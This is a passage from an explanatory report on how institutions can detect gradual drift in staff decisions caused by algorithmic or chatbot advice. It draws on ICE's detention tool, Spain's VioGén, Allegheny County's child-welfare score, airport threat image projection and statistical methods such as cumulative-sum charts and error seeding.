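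Sloan and colleagues also report that Stevenson's fuller study of Kentucky found increases in missed court dates and in crime before trial. Judges may therefore have had a reason besides habit to become stricter again.

### The US immigration detention tool

The immigration tool that ICE introduced in 2012 rated each person's risk of fleeing and risk to public safety as low, medium or high. It then recommended release, detention with the chance of release on bond, or detention without bond, or it left the choice to a supervisor. A supervisor made the final decision in every case.

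ICE didn't publish the scoring rules. Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, describe how they and others obtained them over more than six years through freedom of information requests, appeals, a lawsuit and a settlement. The records included the rules, training materials and 454,891 usable decisions to detain or release someone, with the version of the tool used in each case. Without the version information, an outsider would struggle to connect a change in decisions with a change in the software.

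In February 2015 the tool stopped recommending bond. Over the previous 13 months, officials had offered bond in 14.2% of cases. From February 2015 until October 2016, they offered it in 2.7%. Detention without bond rose from 77.8% to 91.5% between the two periods.

However, a lot else changed at about the same time. The Obama administration announced new enforcement priorities in November 2014, which affected who was arrested. The February update also changed how the tool scored flight risk. Anyone who entered the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now received 14 points, enough alone for a "high" rating, and most evidence of ties to the community no longer counted. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these changes from the loss of the bond recommendation. Still, the New York office offered bond to 559 people in 2014 and to just one in 2016, and a different mix of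 arrests seems unlikely to explain nearly all of that drop.

The tool stopped recommending release on 5 June 2017. Officials said the change aligned the process with an executive order on immigration enforcement, according to Government Executive's *Border Agents Hacked Their 'Risk Assessment' System To Recommend Detention* (2018). Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* compared decisions shortly before and after that date and found that releases fell by about half.

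Decisions changed when the tool stopped recommending release, even though officers had been ignoring those recommendations well over half the time. Officers almost never went against a recommendation to detain, and the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. When officers did order a release, supervisors became more likely to reverse it.

This is strong evidence that the update as a whole reduced releases, but weaker evidence that the missing recommendation did. On the same day, ICE cut the share of cases that the tool referred to supervisors by two-thirds. Supervisors might have released some of those people if the tool had left the decision to them. Hausman also couldn't separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of changes to the flight-risk scores. Albright's Kentucky study is better on this point, because Kentucky calculated risk the same way before and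 after its law.

The short time window matters here because officials had begun to resist release recommendations months before the update. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) reports this pattern in records from the New York office. For people the tool rated a low risk to public safety, overrides rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May. New enforcement instructions had gone out in February. Comparing 2016 with 2018 would therefore attribute these earlier changes to the software update. Comparing the days around 5 June largely avoids this error, unless officers also received new instructions that day.

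Overrides in New York dropped in June, as soon as the tool stopped recommending release. They dropped because the tool now recommended what many officers already wanted to do, not because officers had suddenly come to trust it.

### When staff change the tool

ICE officers also influenced the tool. In January 2014 the agency told its field offices that it was revising the scores to match officers' decisions more closely and reduce overrides. Koulish and Evans point out that this made the agency's measure of success circular, because it judged the tool by how closely the scores matched the decisions they were supposed to guide.

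Koulish and Calvo also found that when officers objected much more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones, later versions of the tool scored people more harshly. Officers who preferred detention could therefore influence colleagues who had no strong preference, because everyone received recommendations from the revised tool.

Sudden changes in the adviser are harder to interpret because an update may come just after an unusual period in the staff's decisions, and may even be a response to it. Suppose benefits officers normally override 10% of recommendations, but one month they happen to override 14%. The supplier adjusts the adviser, and the next month overrides are back at 10%. The adjustment appears to have worked, but overrides would probably have fallen anyway.

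An existing trend can also be mistaken for the effect of an update. If officers have been refusing more claims every month and managers update the adviser to match, refusals may keep rising afterward. An investigator who simply compared refusals before and after the update would attribute to the adviser an increase that the officers had started. The investigator should therefore check whether decisions were already changing before the update, and whether the update caused a jump beyond that trend.

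She should also find out who asked for the update and why. An update released on the supplier's fixed yearly schedule makes a better natural experiment than one that managers requested because they disliked the latest figures.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

A technical fault avoids one of these difficulties, because nobody chooses it to get a particular result. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-abuse hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. A fault caused errors in some of the information used to calculate the scores, so workers saw the wrong score for some reports. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

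Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when going against it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they hadn't been ignoring it altogether. They evidently noticed things about some reports that didn't fit the score.

Researchers can use such a fault to measure how much the tool influences workers. In a hypothetical example, workers investigate 40% of reports correctly scored 10 and 60% of reports correctly scored 15. The fault then displays 15 for some reports that should have shown 10, and workers investigate 45% of them. If they had believed the false score completely, they would have investigated 60%. The error therefore had a quarter of its possible effect (5 of 20 percentage points), and the workers' own judgement prevented the rest.

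This comparison works only if the reports with wrong scores otherwise resemble those with correct ones. If the fault mostly affected families with long histories of contact with the county, workers might treat those reports differently whatever the score. Large errors are also easier to notice than a slight bias. The comparison doesn't show whether workers' overrides improve decisions.

An outage is a weak test of an adviser's influence. Suppose the benefits office's adviser fails for a week in its fifth year, when hiding the advice lowers the approval rate by 1.45 points. The office would decide about 230 claims that week, so the standard error of their approval rate would be about 3 points, too large to detect that difference. Officers might also leave their hardest claims until the adviser was working again. Even a very long outage, like a holdout, would not measure the influence that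 officers had already absorbed.

### Changes with no sharp date

Sudden changes in the tool can show how staff respond when its advice becomes more lenient, stricter or wrong. They are much less useful for detecting influence that grows slowly, because it has no "before" and "after" to compare. If officers trust the adviser a little more each month, the approval rate won't jump on any particular day. Comparing decisions over a short window around a sudden change excludes most slow causes, including this growing trust.

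Suppose the benefits office's adviser has had five yearly updates, and the approval rate jumped by 0.4 points after each one. If none of the jumps later grew or faded, the updates would account for 2 points of the six-point rise. The other 4 points would have arrived gradually. They might come from habituation or, in another office, from needier claimants or new staff. The dates of the updates wouldn't help distinguish these causes.

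A longer window would catch more of the gradual effect, but it would also include more of the effects of other causes. The Texas researchers could not have learned from a two-week window that the effect would disappear, but a five-year window would have required them to rule out changes in police work, judges, crime and the law.

A supplier might update a chatbot without telling the office that uses it. To date the update, the office can run its fixed set of old claims through the chatbot every week and look for the week when the answers change. It can then compare officers' decisions before and after that week. This won't work if the supplier makes hundreds of tiny changes, none of them large enough to notice.

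A gradual launch can also hide the date of the change. If each officer starts using a chatbot when she feels ready, the office has no single starting date. The office could compare each officer's decisions before and after her first use, but she might have started because she had just moved to a new team or fallen behind with her work, which could itself change her decisions. The office would learn more from a planned experiment that gives teams fixed starting dates in random order.

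## Finding gradual change in decision records

When an adviser's influence grows gradually, an office has to look for it in its ordinary records. A list of claims and decisions is enough to show that approvals have risen. To find out why, an investigator needs several other kinds of information, which the office must have recorded at the time.

### What to record

| Field | What it makes possible |
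|---|---|
| Case facts, as they stood on the day | Comparing similar claims when the case mix changes |
| The officer's first judgement, before the advice | Measuring how often advice changes her mind, and following her own standard over the years |
| The advice as she saw it, with the model version | Measuring tilt, dating updates, and running old claims through a new version |
| The decision, in its own field | Counting overrides in each direction |
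| The reason for an override | Telling new evidence apart from a different standard |
| Time spent, and which documents she opened | Checking whether scrutiny declines |

The first judgement is probably the most useful of these and the one an office is least likely to have. In the imaginary benefits office's fifth year, officers would approve 64% of claims before seeing the advice and 65.45% afterwards. A holdout of 600 claims a year could not reliably detect that 1.45 percentage point gap, because its standard error was about 2 points. With first judgements, officers record both an unadvised and an advised decision on every claim. If the advice changed the decision on 3% of claims, the standard error for 600 claims would be only 0.7 points.

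First judgements would also show the slow rise from 60% to 64% in what officers decide before they see any advice. The office would know that the officers' own standard had become more generous, but it couldn't tell from this alone whether they had learned that standard from the adviser or somewhere else.

Asking officers for a first judgement can change how much the AI's advice influences them, which is what the office wants to measure. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti reviewed, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide first. The office could therefore ask for first judgements on only a random 5% of claims, though the influence measured there might be smaller than the influence on the other 95%. Officers would also sometimes change their minds on a second look, with or without advice.

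For a chatbot, "the advice" means the officer's question and the full reply, since the same question may get a different answer later. A supplier can update the model and keep the product name, so the name alone doesn't identify the version.

If officers must write a reason only when they override the adviser, following it takes less work, so the requirement itself raises the agreement rate. The office could avoid this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of the recommendations officers follow.

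Good written reasons for overrides can show whether officers have information that the adviser lacks. For example, a benefits officer might write that the claimant could barely hold a pen at the interview, which no database contains. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) looks for this kind of knowledge among college advisers who work with an algorithm. Overrides can also follow patterns that are harder to justify. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from the algorithm's advice. An office can look for such patterns only if it stores the case facts with the overrides. It should also count overrides in each direction separately, since US immigration officers rejected recommendations to release far more often than recommendations to detain.

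The time officers spend on each claim is harder to interpret. *Discretion in the Loop* cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. If officers spend 20 minutes on a claim instead of 40 and agree with the adviser more often, they may have stopped checking, or the adviser may have saved them from searching a long file. A log of which documents they opened would help, though an officer can open a document without reading it.

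### Spain's 95% figure

Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers a list of questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. The program adds up the answers, giving some more weight than others, and assigns a risk level. The level determines how much protection the woman gets, from occasional checks to a permanent guard.

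A 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, cited in Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), found that officers kept VioGén's automatic risk level in about 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concluded that officers were deferring to the system instead of using their own judgement. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) also treats the figure as a sign that human oversight has become a formality.

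Officers may usually have deferred to VioGén, but an agreement rate alone can't establish that. Officers who would nearly always have chosen the same risk level unaided could also produce a rate of 95%. Chance can't explain the figure, because officers assigning levels at random, in the proportions VioGén showed for active cases in 2021, would have matched the system about 39% of the time.

*From Text to Trust* (2025) used a group who made predictions without AI to measure the "natural degree of agreement", the rate at which people match recommendations they haven't seen. In one of the groups that received AI advice, people matched wrong recommendations less often than the group without AI did. The 95% figure for VioGén has no such comparison.

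The rules also restrict which disagreements can appear in the record. According to Eticas, officers may raise the automatic level but not lower it. If officers agreed with the level in 80 of 100 cases, thought it too low in 5 and thought it too high in 15, they would raise the 5 but could not lower the 15. The record would then show 95% acceptance, even though officers disagreed with the level in 20 cases.

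Officers can also express disagreement by changing their answers. Under the current rules, they may complete the form as often as necessary before the case goes to court, and only the last version goes into the police file. This is officially meant to let them replace "don't know" answers with facts, but an officer who thought the level too low could also raise it by changing an answer she was unsure of. The file would then show only the higher level, which she would appear to have accepted.

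In 2024 officials told The New York Times that police still accepted VioGén's scores about 95% of the time. If that figure came from a new count, acceptance had barely changed in ten years, although a new version in March 2019 almost doubled the number of high-risk cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The steady rate is weak evidence that officers were deferring to the program. High-risk cases were under 1% of active cases, so doubling them would hardly affect the overall rate, and officers who thought the new levels too high couldn't have lowered them.

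A 2020 study by Estévez Mendoza, which Eticas cites, provides somewhat better evidence of deference. Officers relied more on the automatic levels when the pandemic increased their workload. An officer's honest opinion of a case shouldn't depend on how many other cases are waiting, although lockdowns may also have changed the cases themselves.

### A shift that the auditors overlooked

Eticas wrote that the distribution of VioGén's risk levels seemed stable over time. Its own table has these percentages of active cases:

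| Year | "Not appreciated" (lowest level) | Low | Medium or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 2016 | 56% | 36% | 8% |
| 2017 | 50% | 42% | 9% |
| 2018 | 43% | 46% | 11% |
| 2019 | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| 2020 | 49% | 41% | 11% |
| 2021 | 45% | 42% | 13% |

The share of cases at the lowest level fell by about a third, and the share at medium risk or higher more than doubled. Eticas was right that most cases stayed in the bottom two levels, which is probably why the change was easy to miss. An acceptance rate of 95% could have stayed the same throughout.

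The table can't show what caused the shift. The ministry changed its protocol in 2016 and 2019, more women in serious danger may have reported violence, and police may have closed low-risk cases sooner. With the original answers and the version of the formula used for each case, the ministry could run the 2015 answers through the 2021 formula. If the share of cases at the lowest level then fell from 68% to 50%, for example, the new formula would account for 18 points of the 23-point drop.

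One court case shows why the advice and the decision need separate fields. The New York Times reported that VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk "negligible" in 2016, about a month before her husband killed her, and that her family won a case against the state in 2020. But del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a 2020 judgment, apparently in the same case, in which the algorithm produced "low" and the officers recorded "not appreciated" without further enquiries. If that is what happened, the officers lowered the software's rating, and anyone reading a record of only the final level would have wrongly blamed the software.

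### What has replaced the old VioGén

Spain has since changed the software and the rules. A new platform, VioGén-2, has run since October 2024, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025). A new protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. It abolishes the "not appreciated" level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. Officers make the final decision, but they may still raise the automatic level and not lower it. According to the protocol, the system uses no machine learning and its cut-offs don't change as it operates.

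Police must also enter more information about each victim, The New York Times reported in *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The system had 111,166 active, supervised cases in September 2026, according to Baena (2026) in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas*. On 3 December, Borraz (2026) reported in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the caretaker government was preparing another revised protocol, with new risk factors, which the next government would have to launch.

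The old 95% acceptance rate doesn't carry over directly to the new system. Suppose officers used to raise the level in 5 of every 100 cases, and 3 of those changes were from "not appreciated" to "low". Those 3 cases now start at "low", so the same officers with the same opinions would make only 2 changes, and acceptance would rise to 98%.

Override rates can also rise because an adviser issues more warnings. Raji and Liu model a judge who can act on only a limited number each month. If her limit is 40, she overrides 20% of the warnings when the tool issues 50 and 60% when it issues 100. Her override rate rises even though she still acts on 40 warnings and trusts the tool as much as before.

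A randomised holdout would be difficult to defend here, since it would leave some women in danger without a risk score. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies AI's influence on human decisions, told The New York Times that people should give their own decision before they see the AI's. Police officers could record their own risk level first in a sample of cases, and the woman would then be given the higher of the two levels. She would lose no protection, and the ministry would find out how often officers independently reach the same level as the program.

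### Adjusting for case mix

The next job is to remove the part of a change that comes from different cases. Take another benefits office whose approval rate rises from 60% to 66% in five years. It sorts its claims by the strength of the medical evidence:

| | Share of claims, year 0 | Approved, year 0 | Share of claims, year 5 | Approved, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 50% | 80% | 60% | 82% |
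| Weak evidence | 50% | 40% | 40% | 42% |
| All claims | | 60% | | 66% |

If the mix had stayed at half and half, the approval rate in year five would have been 0.5 × 82 + 0.5 × 42, or 62%. The office's approval rate for similar claims has therefore risen by only 2 percentage points, and the other 4 points of the increase come from stronger claims.

Real claims differ in more than one way, so an office would usually fit a statistical model to decisions from before the adviser arrived. The model estimates how likely the old office would have been to approve each new claim. If the estimates for a month average 63% and officers approve 65%, the adjusted change is 2 percentage points. This method assumes that the law hasn't changed and that the recorded facts capture what mattered to the old officers. If they also responded to something nobody wrote down, such as how ill a claimant looked, a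 change in how ill claimants look will appear as drift.

Case facts can also hide drift if the adviser helps to produce them. Suppose a chatbot summarises the medical file and tends to describe moderate back pain as severe. The officer copies "severe" into the record and approves the claim. Adjusting for severity then makes the approval look like the result of a sicker claimant, which hides the adviser's influence. It would be safer to adjust only for facts the adviser can't affect, such as the claimant's age and the doctor's own diagnosis. The office could also have people re-read a sample of files each year without the adviser and record the severity.

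Recorded facts can also change because people report more. A woman whom The New York Times called Luz said VioGén repeatedly rated her low risk because fear and shame had kept her from telling the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme. If interviews improve across a country, recorded cases will look more dangerous even if the violence is the same.

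### The cumulative-sum chart

Once the office has an adjusted approval rate, it has to decide how large a rise should worry it. The simplest method is to compare whole years. In the imaginary benefits office, the average rate rises by 1.2 points between the first and second years. The standard error of that difference is about 0.63 points, so $z$ is about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 2. Between the first and fifth years, the rate rises by 4.8 points and $z$ is about 7.6. That rise is too large to attribute to chance, but by then the adviser has added 1,830 approvals.

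A cumulative-sum chart can find the change sooner, because it adds up small excesses that would mean little in any single month. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Its running total is

$$S(t) = \max(0,\; S(t-1) + x(t) - \text{baseline} - k).$$

Each month, the office takes the approval rate, $x(t)$, subtracts the 60% baseline and an allowance, $k$, and adds the result to a running total. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. If the total would fall below zero, the office resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit, $h$.

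A common choice is half a standard error for $k$ and five standard errors for $h$. The office's monthly standard error is 1.55 points, so $k$ is 0.775 and $h$ is 7.75. If the approval rate rose by exactly 0.1 points a month with no random variation, the chart would develop like this:

| Month | Approval rate | Excess after subtracting $k$ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.7% | −0.075 | 0 |
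| 8 | 60.8% | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 61.2% | 0.425 | 1.125 |
| 16 | 61.6% | 0.825 | 3.825 |
| 19 | 61.9% | 1.125 | 6.900 |
| 20 | 62.0% | 1.225 | 8.125: alarm |

The alarm goes off in about month 20, after 210 extra approvals. Random variation could easily make it several months earlier or later. With the same smooth rise, no single month would be two standard errors above the baseline until month 31.

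Any alarm will sometimes go off by chance. A lower limit gives an earlier warning but more false alarms:

| Limit $h$ | Alarm on the smooth path | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4.65 (three standard errors) | Month 17 | About 10 years |
| 6.20 (four) | Month 19 | About 28 years |
| 7.75 (five) | Month 20 | About 78 years |

With the highest limit, a steady office has roughly a 6% chance of a false alarm in its first five years. If it also ran a chart for falling approvals, the average time between false alarms would halve to about 39 years. A national agency with 100 such offices, each watching only for rising approvals, should expect about one false alarm a year, so it shouldn't treat every alarm as a scandal.

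These figures assume that the office knows its true baseline and that chance variation in one month doesn't affect the next. But a baseline estimated from one year of claims has a standard error of about 0.45 points. If the estimate is too low by that much, false alarms will come about every nine years instead of every 78. Several years of decisions from before the adviser arrived are therefore worth collecting, if the office still has them.

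The baseline has to stay fixed, except for deliberate adjustments for case mix or law. If it were updated each month to the average of the previous 12, the chart could miss slow drift. When approvals rise by 0.1 points a month, each month is only 0.65 points above that average. This is less than the allowance of 0.775, so on the smooth path the total would stay at zero however generous the office became.

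The alarm shows that decisions have changed but doesn't identify the cause. A recession, a new manager or a more generous adviser could all produce the same curve. Investigators often take the last month in which the total was zero as the start of the change, but this can be wrong. In the example, this method gives month 7, although the drift began in month 1, so investigators would look for the cause in the wrong month.

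If officers' first judgements have risen along with final decisions, their own standards have changed. If only the final decisions have risen, the adviser's immediate effect is the more likely cause, and the stored advice will show whether its bias grew. Neither pattern proves the cause, but the office can use either one to decide whether to investigate the staff or the software first.

### AI-written text as a measure of exposure

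Often nobody has recorded who used an adviser at all. The documents that an institution writes can then give a rough idea of its exposure to chatbots. The basic method compares word frequencies. Let $\alpha$ be the share of sentences that a chatbot wrote, $f_H$ the frequency of some word in human sentences and $f_A$ its frequency in chatbot sentences. The frequency in the mixed text should be

$$f = (1-\alpha)f_H + \alpha f_A.$$

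If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of chatbot sentences and 1.8% of an agency's sentences, then $\alpha$, the estimated share of the agency's sentences that a chatbot wrote, is (1.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 20%. Researchers combine many words because any single word can become more common for other reasons. The estimate applies to the whole collection and doesn't identify which sentences a chatbot wrote.

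Liang and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to several kinds of document in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*. They estimated that by late 2024 chatbots had written or substantially altered about 18% of the text in consumers' financial complaints, 24% in company press releases and 14% in United Nations press releases.

In newer work on parliaments, Suvanto and colleagues classify individual paragraphs instead, so a reader can examine the flagged passages. Such counts need correcting for errors. Their latest UK figure is 15%, with a false-alarm rate of about 2.4%. If the program caught 80% of the texts containing chatbot writing, the true share would be (15 − 2.4)/(80 − 2.4), or about 16%. If it caught only half, the share would be about 26%.

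Both methods measure writing, which is only loosely related to advice. A minister who talks through his plans with a chatbot for an hour and then writes his own memo doesn't raise the estimate. The estimates can also drift when the use of AI advice hasn't changed, because new models write differently and people pick up phrases from them.

Exposure estimates are still useful for choosing where to look. Suppose the share of chatbot text in a benefits agency's decision letters rises from zero to 40% over five years, while approvals rise from 60% to 66%. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two things that rise steadily will appear related. The evidence would be stronger if approvals had risen mainly in the teams whose letters changed most, and if those teams had followed the same trend as the others beforehand. Even then, workload could explain both changes, since busy teams might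 use chatbots more and also approve doubtful claims to save time.

### When nobody kept the records

"Autonomous and often undocumented use" of generative AI is already widespread in public administration, according to research by Tangi and colleagues quoted by AlgorithmWatch. To find out what officials ask chatbots, AlgorithmWatch filed freedom of information requests for the prompts that Germany's chancellor, digital minister and research minister had written in their official roles.

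The digital ministry denied any such use by Karsten Wildberger, despite the sessions he had described to *Die Zeit*. The research ministry gave a similar answer about Dorothee Bär. The chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its account. Chancellor Friedrich Merz had himself said in a speech that an AI tool produced ideas and even specific wording for a pension law, but he did not name the tool.

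In the UK, *New Scientist* requested and obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. There were seven questions, including why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

The German replies may be accurate on a narrow reading of "official role", but that reading makes them nearly useless for studying influence. A records rule would work better if it covered any chatbot conversation that contributed to an official decision, wherever it took place. Officials would have good reason to dislike this, because people explore bad ideas before they find good ones. Some would probably stop using chatbots or stop recording the conversations. A ministry could partly address that objection by keeping the conversations closed to the public for some years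 while letting an independent auditor read them.

Government guidance rarely specifies which records to keep. AlgorithmWatch notes that the UK's AI Playbook tells officials to review AI outputs but assumes that the reviewer can identify what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines require traceable results but let authorities decide which steps can use AI. AlgorithmWatch also asks whether prompts, outputs, later changes or reasoning should be visible. It argues that safeguards must compare AI use across officials, because nobody can spot a shared slant by reading one official's file.

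The EU AI Act will require some of this record-keeping. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and their suppliers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and those that police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. Sanz Gallardo puts VioGén in this category. The Spanish government could dispute that, because the Act's definition of AI covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and VioGén uses a fixed formula.

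These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities with systems already in service have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then.

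The law leaves large gaps in the records needed to detect drift. It requires the system to log its own operation, but it doesn't require an officer to record what she thought before she saw the advice. A general chatbot that helps a minister plan a policy isn't on the high-risk list. The six-month minimum is also far too short to detect drift. In the benefits office, approvals would rise by only 0.3 points between the first and second halves of a six-month log, and the standard error of that difference would be about 1.3 points. To compare year five with year one, the office would have to keep its logs for ten times the legal minimum. Data protection law discourages keeping personal details longer than necessary, so the office would need to plan for this from the start, for example by removing names and keeping only the fields needed for the comparison.

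## Planting known errors to test whether staff notice

An office can keep good records for years without anyone noticing what they contain, as happened with the shift in Spain's risk levels. To test whether its staff and charts would detect a problem, an office can use planted errors, which are mistakes or biases that testers deliberately put into an adviser's output. Because the testers know what they changed, they can count the errors staff miss as well as the ones they catch.

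### A slow tilt in practice claims

An officer can catch an isolated error, such as advice to approve a claimant who plainly earns too much, by checking the file. To simulate slow drift, testers change only borderline recommendations, a few more each week. No single file reveals this pattern, but a manager might notice it, or it might show up in a chart of totals.

Suppose the benefits office's 20 officers each decide ten closed claims a week in a training copy of the software. The adviser normally recommends approving 60% of these 200 claims. Testers switch two refusals to approvals in the first week, four in the second and so on, which adds 1 percentage point to the tilt each week. Officers' uptake is one half. The office runs two cumulative-sum charts with the usual settings, which for 200 claims a week put the alarm limit at 17.3. Without random variation, the charts would develop like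 this:

| Week | Tilt in the advice | Running total, recommendations | Rise in approvals | Running total, decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 points | 3.8 | 2 points | 0.3 |
| 7 | 7 points | 16.6 | 3.5 points | 4.1 |
| 8 | 8 points | 22.9: alarm | 4 points | 6.3 |
| 11 | 11 points | – | 5.5 points | 16.1 |
| 12 | 12 points | – | 6 points | 20.4: alarm |

The tilt shows up in the chart of recommendations at 8 points, but in the chart of decisions only at 12. Testers would also record the week any officer or manager first reports a concern. They should write down beforehand what counts as noticing. "It has become generous with back pain" should count if that is what the testers changed, but "it seems a bit off lately" should not.

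Some officers should get the same claims with unaltered advice, because people often report changes that haven't happened. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined 1.26 million votes on AI models that stayed the same, and found that people's standards rose over time. In an experiment in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), participants thought a system was becoming more accurate when it wasn't. If a third of officers with tilted advice and a third of those with unaltered advice say it has changed, the office has no evidence that anyone noticed the tilt.

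This test compresses the imaginary adviser's five-year rise in approvals into 12 weeks. A faster change should be easier to notice, so if all the staff miss it, they would very likely miss the slower one too. If someone catches it, the office learns much less about whether staff would catch a change spread over five years.

Some of the evidence that people overlook gradual changes is poor. Gino and Bazerman reported in a well-known 2009 paper that people are more likely to accept others' misconduct when it worsens gradually. Bazerman later took part in a replication that did not confirm the result, and in February 2025 he wrote on the website Many Co-Authors that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

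No published trial appears to have planted a slowly growing bias in a working institution. The nearest experiments use sudden changes. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed data from chess players whose AI advice abruptly got worse. Their performance fell sharply, then partly recovered over the next ten trials. People can compare suddenly worse advice with what they received just before, but a slowly growing bias gives them no such contrast.

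### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Many use software that inserts stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. When a security officer presses a button to report a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the planted image.

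*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images of prohibited items, shown to 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. The software added a false item to the images of 2.9% of bags, and officers knew that it was monitoring them. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Officers found these in 79% of 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than for the planted images. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

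The planted images therefore help identify which officers are good at the job, but they overstate how many real weapons officers would find. One reason is that some look fake, so officers may learn to spot the software's mistakes instead of the weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 airport officers rated 600 images. After adjustment for sampling, 34% had a visible flaw or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the item among loose things in a tray and 8% when it had placed the item in a bag.

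Officers in Buser and colleagues' study detected more of the planted images over the four years. They may have become more skilled, or they may have memorised the images, since the airport was required to replace only some of them each year. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and a benefits office that reused its planted errors would have the same problem.

Covert tests in the US have gone much worse. In 2015 TIME reported that undercover agents had carried mock explosives or weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 tests. These tests also covered pat-downs, and the agents may have been unusually good at hiding things, so the 4% detection rate isn't directly comparable with the European 79%. Covert test results are classified, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019), a statement to the House of Representatives, so outsiders can't easily tell whether US results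 have improved.

Auditors have also planted false cases in a working benefits system. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) describes applications for subsidised health insurance that GAO submitted for invented people. The federal marketplace approved all four applications for 2024, even though GAO never sent the documents the marketplace had requested for some of them. Of 20 invented applicants for 2025, 18 still had cover in September 2025, costing over $10,000 a month. GAO warns that results from so few cases can't be generalised to all applicants.

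These tests planted false claims rather than false advice, but an auditor could adapt them to look for drift. She could send a benefits office invented borderline claims in its first year and comparable ones in its fifth, then compare the approval rates. This would let her control the case mix. But to detect a rise from 60% to 66% at two standard errors, she would need about 500 invented claims in each year, far more than GAO used.

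### How often people catch wrong advice

The airport figures concern objects in a picture. The closest test for written AI advice is in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), where 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten criteria. They scored each video alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told participants that the system could be wrong and asked them to verify its work, but did not mention the planted errors.

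The participants caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the smallest errors, 41% of the medium ones and 55% of the largest. The researchers had kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, and participants had already formed their own opinion. A benefits officer who reads the recommendation along with the file would probably do worse. A tilt in borderline claims is also smaller than any of these errors.

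Feedback makes a large difference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer chosen in advance. In earlier conversations, the chatbot had always been right for some participants and always wrong for others.

| | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been right | Persuaded by a chatbot that had always been wrong |
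|---|---|---|
| Correct answer shown after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| No correct answers shown | 38% | 48% |

Over only five conversations without feedback, people did not learn to distrust even the chatbot that was always wrong.

An office therefore has to decide when to reveal its planted errors. Revealing each one immediately, as airports do, trains officers to spot them, but ordinary claims don't provide that feedback, so the results may not reflect normal vigilance. To measure that, the office should wait until the test is over. It has to wait if it is testing for a slow tilt, because revealing one altered recommendation would alert officers to the rest.

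The office should also count how often officers reject good advice, because an officer who always ignored the adviser would pass every planted-error test. In one of the datasets that Liu reanalysed, people who resisted misleading advice about art tended to do worse when the advice was correct.

### Estimating what staff have missed

Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a large agency plants 40 tilts in its practice claims, each affecting a different medical condition. Staff catch 10 of them. During the same period they also find 6 real tilts that nobody planted. If they catch the same share of real tilts as of planted ones, then

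$$\text{real tilts} = 6 \times \frac{40}{10} = 24.$$

The agency would still have 18 real tilts to find. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, to estimate how many bugs remain in a program.

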